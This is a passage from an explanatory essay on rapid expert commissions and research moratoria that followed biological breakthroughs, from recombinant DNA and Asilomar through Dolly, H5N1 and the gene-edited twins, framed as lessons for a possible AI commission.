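# Rapid expert commissions after surprising scientific breakthroughs, and what one for AI would need

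## What rapid expert commissions are and how fast they have worked

A rapid commission is a group of experts who advise on policy or ethics after an unexpected scientific announcement, with a deadline usually weeks or months away. The members read the science, hear witnesses, debate, and report their recommendations to whoever asked for them. Governments and scientific academies have used such groups since the 1970s, mostly when biologists did something that nobody had yet written rules for. The same need arises when an AI system suddenly proves more capable than policymakers had planned for. Biology has the longer experience, and five episodes between 1973 and 2018 left enough letters, press releases and reports to compare.

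A commission's convener is the president, agency, academy or international body that asks for its advice. Its charge is the written question, with its limits and deadline. The charge can be very short. In his two-paragraph *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro* (1997), US President Bill Clinton asked an existing ethics panel to review the legal and ethical issues of cloning and to recommend, within ninety days, "possible federal actions to prevent its abuse".

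Often the convener also takes an interim measure that holds until the commission reports. Eight days after that letter, Clinton's (1997) *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* barred federal agencies from funding any attempt to clone a person.

### The five surprises

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a small ring of DNA carrying antibiotic resistance genes into *E. coli*, a common human gut bacterium, where the ring copied itself and worked, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Other biologists feared that the technique could turn harmless microbes into ones that make toxins or cause cancer.

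In February 1997, a team in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep it had cloned from a cell of an adult ewe. The team moved the cell's nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, into an egg without a nucleus. According to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, the experiment differed from earlier work because it showed that the genes of an adult cell could start over and direct the growth of a whole new animal. People immediately asked whether somebody would try it with humans.

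On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a US research laboratory, announced that it had made a bacterial cell that ran on a synthetic genome. Its scientists had built a bacterium's full set of genes from chemicals and put it into a cell of a different species, which then reproduced. Some commentators called this an early case of creating life. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues rejected that description in *New Directions* (2010), because the host cell was already alive and the genome was a variant of one found in nature.

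The bird flu surprise of 2011 came from two unpublished manuscripts, one from Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin. The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that both teams had produced mutations that let the virus travel through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. The results were a valuable warning about what the virus could become, but they might also have shown others how to make it.

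The last case began on 25 November 2018, when news media reported that He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in China, had altered the DNA of embryos and that a woman had given birth to twin girls as a result. The National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019) records that he had tried to disable CCR5, a gene involved in HIV infection. This was germline editing, a change to eggs, sperm or embryos that children can inherit, and countries including China and France already had rules against using it for reproduction.

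### Who asks, and what the answer is worth

Presidents convened the 1997 and 2010 commissions, US health officials convened the bird flu review, and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up its own committee after the birth of the gene-edited twins. Scientists who can't convene a commission themselves can still prompt one. In 1973 participants at a research conference appealed to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who turned to the biochemist Paul Berg. In July 1974 Berg's group published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on certain experiments and asking the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. NIH did so that October.

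The main difference between these bodies and a regulator is that they could not order anyone to do anything. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises US agencies on research that people could misuse, recommended that the bird flu papers be published without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed the advice to the authors and journal editors, and NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) describes it as "non-binding". The board changed its advice the following spring, but it still did not make the decision. In his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the new advice, and noted that the Dutch government was running its own review.

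Advice can work much like a rule, however. The NIH committee of 1974 drafted safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, and the NIH director issued them in June 1976. They were not legally regulations, but the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says scientists followed them partly for fear of losing NIH funding. The distinction can't have mattered much to a laboratory that depended on NIH grants.

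An accident inquiry, by contrast, works out what happened in a single event and why, as the Rogers Commission did after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. The 2018 case called for both kinds of work. The scientists who had organised a genome editing summit in Hong Kong that same week wanted an independent assessment to verify He's claims, which is an inquiry, while WHO asked its committee how the world should govern human genome editing from then on. According to WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), even safety and efficacy lay outside the committee's remit.

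An ordinary academy study gives the same sort of advice as a rapid commission but usually takes a year or more. The US National Academies of Sciences and Medicine and Britain's Royal Society ran one on heritable genome editing after news of the gene-edited twins. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), by the International Commission on the Clinical Use of Human Germline Genome Editing, reports that a separate oversight board approved the task and the members, and that the commission deliberated from about June 2019 to March 2020. It held three meetings and four public webinars and received 83 responses to a call for evidence. Outside reviewers then reviewed the draft, and the report came out on 3 September 2020. Of the 21 months between the news and the report, the members spent about nine deliberating, and most of the other twelve went on setting up the commission, review and publication.

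### Standing and ad hoc bodies

A standing body can skip the setup stage because it already has members, staff and rules when the surprise comes. A convener creates an ad hoc body for a single question, and the body dissolves after it reports.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission was a standing body when Dolly was announced, but it had only recently begun meeting. A White House summary dates the order creating it to 3 October 1995 and its inaugural meeting to 4 October 1996, less than five months before the announcement. Had Dolly been announced a year earlier, the commission would have existed but not yet met. The commission reported that Clinton's request for advice on cloning put its earlier work, on research subjects and genetic information, on hold for several months.

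The NSABB was better established. It had first met in 2005, and by the time the bird flu papers arrived it had a written framework for weighing the risks and benefits of publishing dangerous research, so it did not have to invent a method while the journals waited. President Obama's bioethics commission was new. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Presidential Bioethics Commission Comes to Penn* reports that its chair, Amy Gutmann, had held the post since November 2009, but the synthetic genome was the commission's first topic. The commission held all three of its public hearings in the last five months of its seven-month review, according to its press release (Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 2010).

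### How long the answers took

The table counts days from the surprise to the published advice. It has two rows for the twins, because WHO and the academies each produced a report. A dash in the deadline column means only that the documents cited here give no date.

| Surprise | Body and convener | Deadline set | Delivered | Days from surprise | Members | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
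| Recombinant DNA, summer 1973 | New advisory committee, NIH | — | 23 June 1976 | Over 1,000 (625 from the committee's creation) | 12, later 15 | Forbid some experiments, contain the rest |
| Dolly, 24 February 1997 | National Bioethics Advisory Commission (standing), President Clinton | 90 days | 9 June 1997 | 105 | 18 | Keep the moratorium, legislate a ban on cloning children |
| Synthetic bacterial genome, 20 May 2010 | Presidential bioethics commission (standing, but new), President Obama | Six months | 16 December 2010 | 210 | 13 | No new regulation or moratorium, but continuing review |
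| Bird flu papers, October 2011 | NSABB (standing), US government | — | 20 December 2011 | 50 to 80 | 18 voting | Publish the conclusions, leave out the methods |
| Gene-edited twins, 25 November 2018 | New expert committee, WHO | 12 to 18 months from March 2019 | 12 July 2021 | 960 | 18 | International oversight, registries, reporting of illegal work |
| Gene-edited twins, 25 November 2018 | Ad hoc commission, US academies and Royal Society | — | 3 September 2020 | 648 | 18 | No clinical use until edits are reliably precise |

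The 23 June date for the NIH guidelines comes from NIH's own release, NIH (1976), although one of the National Library of Medicine's histories puts them in July. The delivery date for the Dolly report comes from the transmittal letter in the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings* (1997). The bird flu count is a range because NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012) gives only the month the papers were submitted. The board was quicker than the table suggests, because Keim, its acting chair, told the US Senate in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012) that it had voted in November, some weeks before the public heard. Its membership figure comes from its second review, in March 2012. The WHO date, 12 July 2021, comes from Lowry's *WHO Panel Recommends Global Standards for Oversight and Governance* (2021), a story published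 the next day.

The three standing bodies answered in two to seven months, while the new ones took between 21 months and about three years. Both presidential commissions missed their deadlines, Shapiro's by 15 days and Gutmann's by 26. WHO's committee overran by far more. When WHO announced the members in February 2019, it expected the committee to agree a workplan for the next 12 to 18 months (WHO, 2019), and even the longer period would have ended in September 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic began during that period and must account for some of the delay, though nobody can say how much.

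The committee's slow start is easier to date. WHO announced the committee on 14 December 2018, 19 days after the news, which is quick for an international organisation. It then ran an open call, drew members from all six of its regions, and named them on day 81. They first met on day 113. The American cloning commission had finished its work more than a week sooner than that, counting from the surprise that prompted it.

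Still, five cases cannot prove a cause, and these five differ in too many ways. All the standing bodies were American panels advising American officials, and the NSABB had only two manuscripts to judge. WHO's committee had to propose governance for every kind of human genome editing in every country. The NIH committee, the only new body that was purely national, was also slow, but it was writing detailed laboratory rules and went through several drafts. A fair test would need a standing international body that faced a surprise of this kind, and none of the five cases had one.

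New groups also seem able to work fast when the question is small. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit called He's work irresponsible in their closing statement, four days after the news broke. Berg's group first met in April 1974 and had published its letter by late July. WHO's committee advised at its first meeting, 114 days after the news, that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible for now. Shapiro's commission had taken about as long to answer Clinton. So the size of the question probably matters as much as the age of the body. The convener's pace matters too. The committee gave its advice in March 2019, but the Director-General did not announce that he had accepted it until 26 July, in WHO's *Statement on governance and oversight of human genome editing* (2019).

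## Setting the question and the deadline: the 90-day cloning review of 1997

A convener influences a rapid commission most before the work begins, by wording the charge and choosing the deadline. President Clinton did both for the cloning review on 24 February 1997, the day the American press reported Dolly. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) then spent 15 weeks deciding what his question covered and trying to answer it on time.

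### What Clinton asked and what the commission answered

Clinton had asked how to prevent abuse of the technique, but the only abuse he named was its possible use "to clone human embryos". He did not define cloning or say whether the commission should also look at animals, patents or privately funded work.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission answered a slightly different question. It asked whether anyone should use the Dolly technique to create a child, by placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb and letting it develop to birth. The commission said it left out embryos made only for research because an NIH panel, the administration and Congress had all recently dealt with embryo research, and because the new technique added no new ethical issue to it. The new issue was the prospect of a "delayed" genetic twin, a child with the same genes as someone already living or dead. The commission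 did widen its task in one respect, by covering private clinics and laboratories as well as federally funded ones.

Narrowing the question was sensible, and it's hard to see how 18 people could otherwise have agreed on anything in 90 days. But the commission barely answered the president's stated worry. Federal rules already barred using government money to make embryos for research, no federal rule covered private money, and the commission left that situation unchanged.

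Even the narrow question required the commission to define its terms. Scientists also use the word "cloning" for the routine copying of genes and cells, and scientific societies told the commission that a careless ban could stop that work. At the meeting of 2 May, according to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's (1997) transcript, the chair, Harold Shapiro, said that three or four members had met the night before and misunderstood each other until they agreed on what they meant. Five weeks later, on the day the commission hoped to vote, the law professor Alexander Capron was still asking whether the phrase "somatic cells" (body cells) included the cells of an embryo.

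### Fifteen weeks

The ninety days ended on Sunday 25 May. The commission already had a full agenda when they began. James Childress, who chaired its subcommittee on research subjects, recalls in *Reflections on the National Bioethics Advisory Commission and Models of Public Bioethics* (2017) that Clinton's 1995 order had made protecting people in research the commission's first priority. Raub, the acting executive director, told Congress in May that this subcommittee and the one on genetics had revised their plans for the year to need less time and labour. He had eight full-time and four part-time staff and a budget of about $1.6 million, and he was running the commission alongside another government job. Applications for a permanent director closed on 4 June, five days before the report went to the president.

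Members split into informal working groups to pursue several sets of issues at once, while the staff found witnesses and hired scholars. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission commissioned eight papers, according to its *1996-1997 Annual Report* (1998), including an assessment of the ethical arguments on both sides, a survey of American law, a comparison of other countries' rules and a history of earlier research moratoria. The first hearing, on 13 and 14 March, began 17 days after Clinton's letter and had 12 invited speakers. They included Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Muslim scholars, because Clinton had called human creation a matter of morality and spirituality as well as science. Pollner (1997), in *The Ethics of Cloning*, a report for an NIH newsletter, describes the witnesses as "hastily gathered" and notes that animal rights activists dressed as sheep interrupted the session.

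Two biologists testified in April, and the commission was still taking evidence on day 67, 2 May, when Elisa Eiseman of the research organisation RAND presented a survey of scientific societies. By then members had first drafts of only the introduction and the science chapter, and Shapiro described neither as complete or even adequate. He asked for comments by the following Monday and for drafts of everything else within about ten days. The trade publication BioCentury reported in *Cloning report nears its deadline; Putting a chill on press releases* (1997) that the commission planned to finish a draft by the middle of May and have a final version for Clinton on 27 May, the first working day after the deadline.

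The plan failed on 17 May, when Shapiro opened what should have been the last meeting by telling members that they would need another one (National Bioethics Advisory Commission [NBAC], 1997, transcript). Under American law, an advisory committee of this kind must meet and reach its conclusions in public, and NBAC announced its meetings 15 working days ahead. Shapiro did not know whether the lawyers could shorten the notice. If they couldn't, any new meeting would fall after the deadline, and the only later date that the commission had already announced was 7 June. If the commission could have met again after a week, it might have finished only a few days late.

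The work was still rushed despite the extra time. Members received the draft late on the night before the 7 June meeting, or that same morning. In the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's (1997) transcript, Shapiro apologises, promises breaks for reading and reminds everyone that "we can't start rewriting the report today". But outside experts had reviewed every chapter, and members had already discussed earlier versions of most of them. The main conclusion was also already public. Baptist Press quoted a *Washington Post* story of 4 June that said the commission had aimed for "the common ground of safety concerns". The last meeting probably improved the text more than it changed the advice. Shapiro delivered the report at the White House on 9 June, and Clinton sent Congress a bill that day that followed its main recommendations.

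### Why safety, and why an expiry date

Everyone on the commission agreed that, given the science of 1997, trying to clone a child would be unacceptably dangerous for the fetus and the child. But Shapiro told Clinton in his covering letter that the commission could not agree on all the ethical issues. Some members feared that a cloned child would have a weaker sense of individuality, or that parents would come to treat children as objects. Members had to weigh these concerns against reproductive choice, privacy and freedom of research.

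Based on that partial agreement, the commission advised Clinton to keep his ban on federal funding and immediately ask private clinics and scientists to follow it voluntarily. Congress should then make it illegal for anyone to try to create a child by this technique. The law should include a sunset clause, ending it after a suggested three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Before it expired, an oversight body would report on the science and the ethical debate.

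The commission worried that a permanent ban would stay in place even if the danger that justified it went away, because few people would ever want to clone a child and they would be a weak lobby for repeal. It considered three designs for a sunset clause: a fixed number of years, a body that would decide when the ban should end, and a combination in which a body reports at a set time. It recommended the combination, but conceded that an expiry date could reduce the public confidence that a ban would bring.

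The deadline kept at least one recommendation out. Before Dolly, Childress's subcommittee had been close to proposing that federal protections for research subjects should cover privately funded studies too. On 17 May the law professor Alta Charo argued for putting this in the cloning report, calling it a simple first step. Steven Holtzman, a biotechnology executive, supported the idea but pointed out that the commission had no report to back it up. The physician Bernard Lo added that a fertility clinic could avoid the protections by saying it was treating a patient, not doing research. The final report lists the general proposal only as a policy option, and its recommendation covers only cloning: if Congress passes no ban, or later lifts it, researchers must run trials with independent review and informed consent before anyone offers cloning as a treatment.

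Two European panels are evidence that the deadline was not also the reason for the commission's silence on the deeper moral questions. France's national ethics committee, the CCNE (1997), issued its *Reply to the President of the French Republic on the subject of reproductive cloning* on 22 April, 57 days after the news of Dolly reached Washington. It argued from the nature of the person, and called cloning a child "an unacceptable upheaval of the human condition".

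The European Commission's president, Jacques Santer, also turned to a standing panel in February. This was the European Commission's Group of Advisers on the Ethical Implications of Biotechnology, whose *Opinion on Ethical Aspects of Cloning Techniques* (1997) is dated 28 May, 93 days after Clinton's letter. The biologist Anne McLaren led the drafting. The group based its opinion on a single round table of interested parties in April, where NBAC held five meetings. Its main conclusions were these:

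- Governments should prohibit any attempt to produce a genetically identical person from the cell of an adult or child.
- In countries that license embryo research, scientists could use the technique to study or relieve disease, but must never place the embryo in a womb.
- Scientists may clone animals for research under licensing and with strict regard to welfare. For farm animals, the aims and methods must also be ethically justified, and breeders must preserve genetic diversity.

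According to *Biotechnology ethics advisors give opinion on cloning*, a summary by the EU's research news service, CORDIS, the group condemned human reproductive cloning because it carries high risks, treats people as instruments and invites eugenics.

A panel can reach a moral conclusion in three months or less, but NBAC did not. Shapiro's explanation was that Americans share no single ethical theory, hold many religious views, and traditionally leave contested acts to individual conscience when they harm nobody else. The commission also thought the government should limit reproductive choices only when the benefits to society clearly outweigh them, and it had to consider that courts might one day treat cloning as part of a right to have children. Even then, danger to the child could justify a ban. Safety was therefore the argument most likely to win agreement from a divided commission and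 survive a lawsuit, and a longer deadline would probably not have changed that.

### The objections

The harshest early criticism came from the Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), an advocacy group now called the ETC Group. Its director, Pat Mooney, accused the commission of having "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues" and of reducing a moral debate to the safety of mother and embryo. RAFI objected that companies could still clone human embryos in the laboratory and that the commission had said nothing about the ethics of cloning animals. It also said the commission had ignored patent filings by the Roslin Institute, which created Dolly, even though their claims covered all mammals, including humans. RAFI called the proposal a "placebo ban" because it expected the technique to need at least five years of work before anyone would dare to use it on a person, and the law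 would have lapsed by then.

The complaint about timing is partly right. The commission wanted Congress to look again around the time cloning might become safe, so it would not have disputed the dates. The disagreement is over what happens if Congress does nothing. Under a sunset clause the ban would then end, which is a large concession for anyone who thinks cloning a child is wrong in itself. RAFI's complaint about animals and patents is stronger. Clinton's wording allowed the commission to consider both. In about the same time, the European advisers set conditions for animal cloning and also asked the EU to write its condemnation of human cloning into a coming law on biotechnology patents. NBAC said only that existing animal welfare rules were enough.

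The charge that the commission sidestepped the ethics is less fair. The report has a chapter on religious views and another on ethics, and Shapiro warned colleagues on 7 June against treating the executive summary as the whole of it. Childress, who led the work on religion, had found thinkers who would never allow cloning and others who would allow it under strict rules. His last correction to the religion chapter presented religious ideas as a contribution to "a broader societal discussion". The commission treated the whole moral dispute in the same way, setting out the arguments, declining to choose between them and asking the government to keep the debate going. This is a reasonable defence of the report, but a weaker one of the proposed law, which rested on safety alone and was the part Congress would vote on.

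By 2 May, 31 scientific societies had replied to the survey, and 19 had answered its specific questions. A large majority of those 19 wanted to prohibit the use of cloning to produce a child, but no society supported a state or federal law against it, and many opposed one. The commission recommended a law anyway. One biologist had estimated that at least ten American fertility clinics already had the necessary technology, and the professional societies for infertility medicine had not joined the American Medical Association in calling the practice unacceptable. The commission thought researchers might keep a voluntary promise but doubted that every clinic would.

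### Six days for the cow-human cells

In November 1998 Clinton gave the same commission a much shorter deadline. A company, Advanced Cell Technology, had reportedly fused a human cell with a cow's egg to make embryonic stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. *Effort to Make Part‑Human, Part‑Cow Cells Troubles Clinton* (Wade, 1998), in the *New York Times*, reported that the president wrote to Shapiro on Saturday 14 November. He asked the commission to consider the experiment at its meeting the following Tuesday and report back "as soon as possible". He also asked it to review stem cell research as a whole, but set no such urgent date for that.

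The evidence was thin, and the company had published nothing. *President Clinton's Request re: Embryonic Stem Cells*, a transcript of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's discussion, shows members questioning one outside expert, the embryologist Ralph Brinster, over a telephone line so poor that he often asked them to repeat themselves. Charo asked whether the fused cell could develop into a baby. Brinster replied that he couldn't say and knew of no published information that would answer the question. Michael West of Advanced Cell Technology also attended and took questions.

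Shapiro answered Clinton on 20 November, six days after the request. His letter, which appears in full with the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998), handles the missing facts by dividing the problem into three questions:

- Could the fused cell become a child if a doctor placed it in a womb? The evidence was insufficient, but nobody should be permitted to try.
- Is it a human embryo? The evidence was again insufficient, and if it is one, the ethical concerns that surround all embryo research apply.
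- If it is not an embryo, what remains? No totally new ethical issue, because scientists already combine human and animal material to make useful medicines.

This form is useful for any panel that has to report before the facts are known, because the advice holds whatever scientists later find. The commission could work quickly partly because its firmest conclusion, on creating a child, rested on its cloning report from the year before.

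The panel's fast pace caused a problem after the first day's discussion. *EMBRYO RESEARCH*, a press summary by California Healthline, shows that newspapers reported that the panel thought the technique raised no new moral issues. On the second day, according to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Thomas Murray called the *New York Times* account "a terrible misrepresentation" of what many members thought. Shapiro decided to move the statement about what nobody should be permitted to do nearer the top of the letter. He then finished the letter himself, with the members trusting his judgment on the wording.

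On the broader request, the commission's executive director told senators that members wanted a report built on "answerable and timely questions" and aimed to finish by about June 1999 (Meslin, 1999, *Testimony on Stem Cell Research*). They also planned for possible interim conclusions, since NIH was waiting to fund the research. On 9 March, Shapiro (1999) sent the NIH director a staff draft of ethical and legal points to consider, and the full report came out later that year.

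### Choosing the question and the deadline

A narrow question makes a commission more likely to agree and its advice easier to act on, but critics will ask about whatever the question leaves out. Whoever writes the charge should therefore say what it excludes and who will deal with that instead. Clinton's letter did neither, so the commission had to decide for itself what to exclude, and was then blamed for its choice.

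A thirty-day deadline suits a question that sitting members can answer from public facts, such as whether a temporary halt should continue. The notice rule makes anything more ambitious difficult for an American panel. A panel with no meeting scheduled can't hold one until about day 21, so it would have to announce its voting meeting before it had heard any evidence.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had time in its 90 days to hear evidence and agree on one prohibition, but evidence took up the first 67 days and left just over three weeks for drafting, argument and a vote. A panel with the same deadline should stop taking evidence at about the halfway point. In its first week, it should also announce a spare public meeting for a date shortly before the report is due.

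A 180-day deadline would have fallen in late August 1997. The extra time might have let Childress's subcommittee finish the analysis behind its proposal on private research, and the commission could have invited comments on a complete draft. It probably would not have settled the moral dispute. A longer deadline does not guarantee a punctual report, since the synthetic genome commission of 2010 had six months and was also late.

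When a surprise raises one urgent question and several that need longer study, the two-part request of 1998 looks like the best model. The convener asks for a short answer within days or weeks and a full report months later. The commission has to put its firmest conclusion first in the short answer and state plainly that the answer is provisional, or reporters will treat it as final.

Some signs of a badly set charge appear while the panel is still working. Two-thirds of the way through, members may still be arguing over what the main word in the charge means. They may also want to add recommendations they have no analysis to support, which suggests that the question is too narrow for the problem or the deadline too short for the question. If the only possible date for a vote falls after the deadline, the convener probably overlooked the panel's own rules when setting it.

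The most serious sign is a question that depends on facts nobody on the panel can see. In 1998 the commission could question West but had no published results to check his answers against. If a convener knows that one company holds the evidence, it can ask the company for its data on the same day it asks the panel for advice.

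## Pausing the work while experts deliberate: recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

While a commission deliberates, laboratories continue the work in question unless someone persuades or orders them to stop. Clinton ordered his own agencies to stop paying for human cloning. Molecular biologists had gone further in July 1974, when they asked one another to observe a moratorium, a halt to one kind of work for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. No law required it, but the halt lasted until they agreed to end it seven months later.

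### From a conference vote to a published call

By 1972 biologists in California had an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves sticky ends, so any two pieces cut with it can join. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer described what it could do at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, and somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that two worried researchers then asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. Only half a day of the conference remained, and the next morning the people still there took about half an hour to vote to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee. They also agreed to publish the request.

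Singer and Söll dated their letter 17 July 1973, and *Science* printed it in September. The academy's president passed it to a new division, whose leaders asked Singer who should run the committee. She suggested Paul Berg of Stanford University. His group first met on 17 April 1974, nine months after the letter. In the meantime, researchers had put toad DNA into *E. coli* and joined fruit fly DNA to plasmids, small rings of DNA.

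In 1971 Berg had planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. When a colleague phoned to object that the result might end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut, Berg put off that part of the work. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to find a couple of years later that scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment.

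The seven scientists who met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April settled the matter in a day. Berg remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Publishing the call took another three months. The academy's president did not want it to look like a private letter, so the group became an official academy committee, and reviewers helped turn a draft about what the signers themselves would give up into an appeal to all scientists. Boyer's collaborator, Stanley Cohen, arrived a day late, learned that nobody at the meeting worked on plasmids and threatened to write his own letter. Berg eventually invited Cohen and Boyer, who had done the most to invent the technique, and two others to sign, bringing the total to eleven.

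On 18 July 1974 the academy released the letter. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that such bacteria do not already carry, or combinations of resistance that do not exist in nature
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses

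They asked only that scientists "carefully weigh" plans to put animal DNA into bacteria, so the toad and fruit fly work could continue. The halt would last until the hazards were better understood or scientists had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also asked for an NIH advisory committee, which NIH created on 7 October 1974, and for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their request would delay, or even end, some worthwhile experiments.

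Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama wrote a 16-page reply, in which he pledged to stop experiments he was already doing and argued for tighter limits. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British laboratory that studied gut infections, complained to *Nature* that the statement was pompous. He was angry partly because the journal had dropped a word from the text, so the signers seemed to want to ban research he had done for years.

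### The rule agreed at Asilomar

The promised meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with about 150 participants whom Berg had chosen. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

Berg and Singer (1995) later conceded in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the 1975 Asilomar conference had few data to judge by. The experiments that could have supplied the data were often on hold. The useful new idea was biological containment, which Sydney Brenner of Cambridge promoted in an afternoon session. Scientists already knew how to contain microbes with special cabinets and sealed rooms. Brenner wanted them also to use bacteria, plasmids and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A group of virus specialists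 worked late that night and had a safer virus designed on paper by morning.

On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to leave with an agreement. The organisers wrote a draft overnight, and on the last morning Brenner forced a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," which passed overwhelmingly. Berg put the whole statement to a vote as the lunch bell rang, and four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

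*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a class of experiments that nobody should do yet. Its central rule was that "the effectiveness of the containment should match, as closely as possible ...".

| Level | Main precautions | Example of work at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
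| Low risk | No sucking liquids up by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | DNA from frogs, fish and simpler animals, in the safest available host |
| Moderate risk | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened hosts | DNA from mammals and birds, or from animal viruses |
| High risk | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts | Adding drug resistance to the more dangerous human pathogens |
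| Deferred | None adequate yet | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, and cultures over ten litres that could make harmful products |

The levels reflected guesses about hidden dangers. Mammal DNA ranked above frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. The two kinds of barrier could partly substitute for each other, so a scientist with a more thoroughly weakened bacterium might later be able to use a simpler laboratory. The organisers called the assignments interim and expected to move experiments up or down a level as evidence came in.

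NIH's new committee met immediately after the conference and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Permanent guidelines took another 16 months. A July 1975 draft drew many critical letters, most of them from people who thought it was too lax, and in December the committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item. NIH issued the final guidelines in June 1976, and the Federal Register published them on 7 July.

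The physical levels became P1 to P4 in the guidelines, from ordinary good practice to air locks and showers. The National Library of Medicine describes a separate scale, EK1 to EK3, for the *E. coli* strains. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, which rarely settles in the human bowel. At EK2, scientists had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. Each type of experiment had a rating on both scales.

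### Why the pause held, and what it cost

Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper the cloning commission ordered in 1997, reports no known violation of the voluntary moratorium. Berg and Singer, who helped to organise it, say that everyone observed it. But nobody was inspecting laboratories, so someone could have broken it without being found out. A breach at the University of California, San Francisco in early 1977, after the guidelines were in force, stayed out of the press until September. Still, molecular biologists were competitive and talkative, and anyone who wanted credit for an experiment would have had to reveal it.

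Several things made compliance easy. The technique was new, and the field's leading researchers, from 13 countries, fitted into one chapel at Asilomar. They depended on the same few funders. NIH paid for most American work on recombinant DNA and gave grants to some European laboratories. France's national research agency imposed the same moratorium through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974. The list of forbidden work was short enough that most biologists lost nothing by complying, and the others knew that a meeting would be held early in 1975 to discuss the restrictions.

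Watson's outburst suggests that the pause would have been much harder to maintain for another year. Cook-Deegan compares the pause to drivers holding position for "a few laps under the caution flag" and thinks scientists would have resisted a permanent limit far more.

The 1977 breach supports him. NIH's committee had provisionally approved a new plasmid, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in San Francisco for only six months, heard about the approval secondhand by telephone and apparently did not know that certification was a separate step. He used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene, racing other groups day and night while the committee met only once a quarter. In March he destroyed the bacteria, and after NIH certified another plasmid in April he cloned the gene again. Cook-Deegan describes the replacement as technically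 inferior and less safe, which means the rule made the experiment slightly more dangerous. Twenty years later, lawyers were still arguing over what the episode meant for the university's patent.

The 1974 pause itself did less harm, but it affected some scientists more than others. Yi (2025) follows recombinant DNA experiments that two of Berg's graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, planned, carried out and abandoned. A senior scientist can turn to another project for seven months more easily than a student can. The pause also made the public suspicious, because by stopping voluntarily the scientists signaled that the work might be dangerous. Fredrickson counts half a decade of recrimination before relations recovered.

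The pause and the rules that followed may not have prevented any accidents. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without incident. Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge Asilomar by facts that nobody had in 1975, and he is right, but a convener should still consider that the danger may be imaginary. Even if it was in this case, delaying a short list of experiments by seven months was a small loss. The stricter rules that followed lasted much longer and were not substantially loosened until the end of 1978.

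### Three other ways to hold a field still

| Interim measure | Whom it bound | What it covered | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton's order of 4 March 1997 | Federal agencies | Public money for cloning a person | Private clinics remained free to try |
| Bird flu pause, January 2012 | The scientists who signed | Making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | 60 days became about a year |
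| Mirror bacteria warning, December 2024 | Nobody formally | Creating a type of organism that does not exist yet | Some funders refused the work, but there was no global moratorium by February 2026 |

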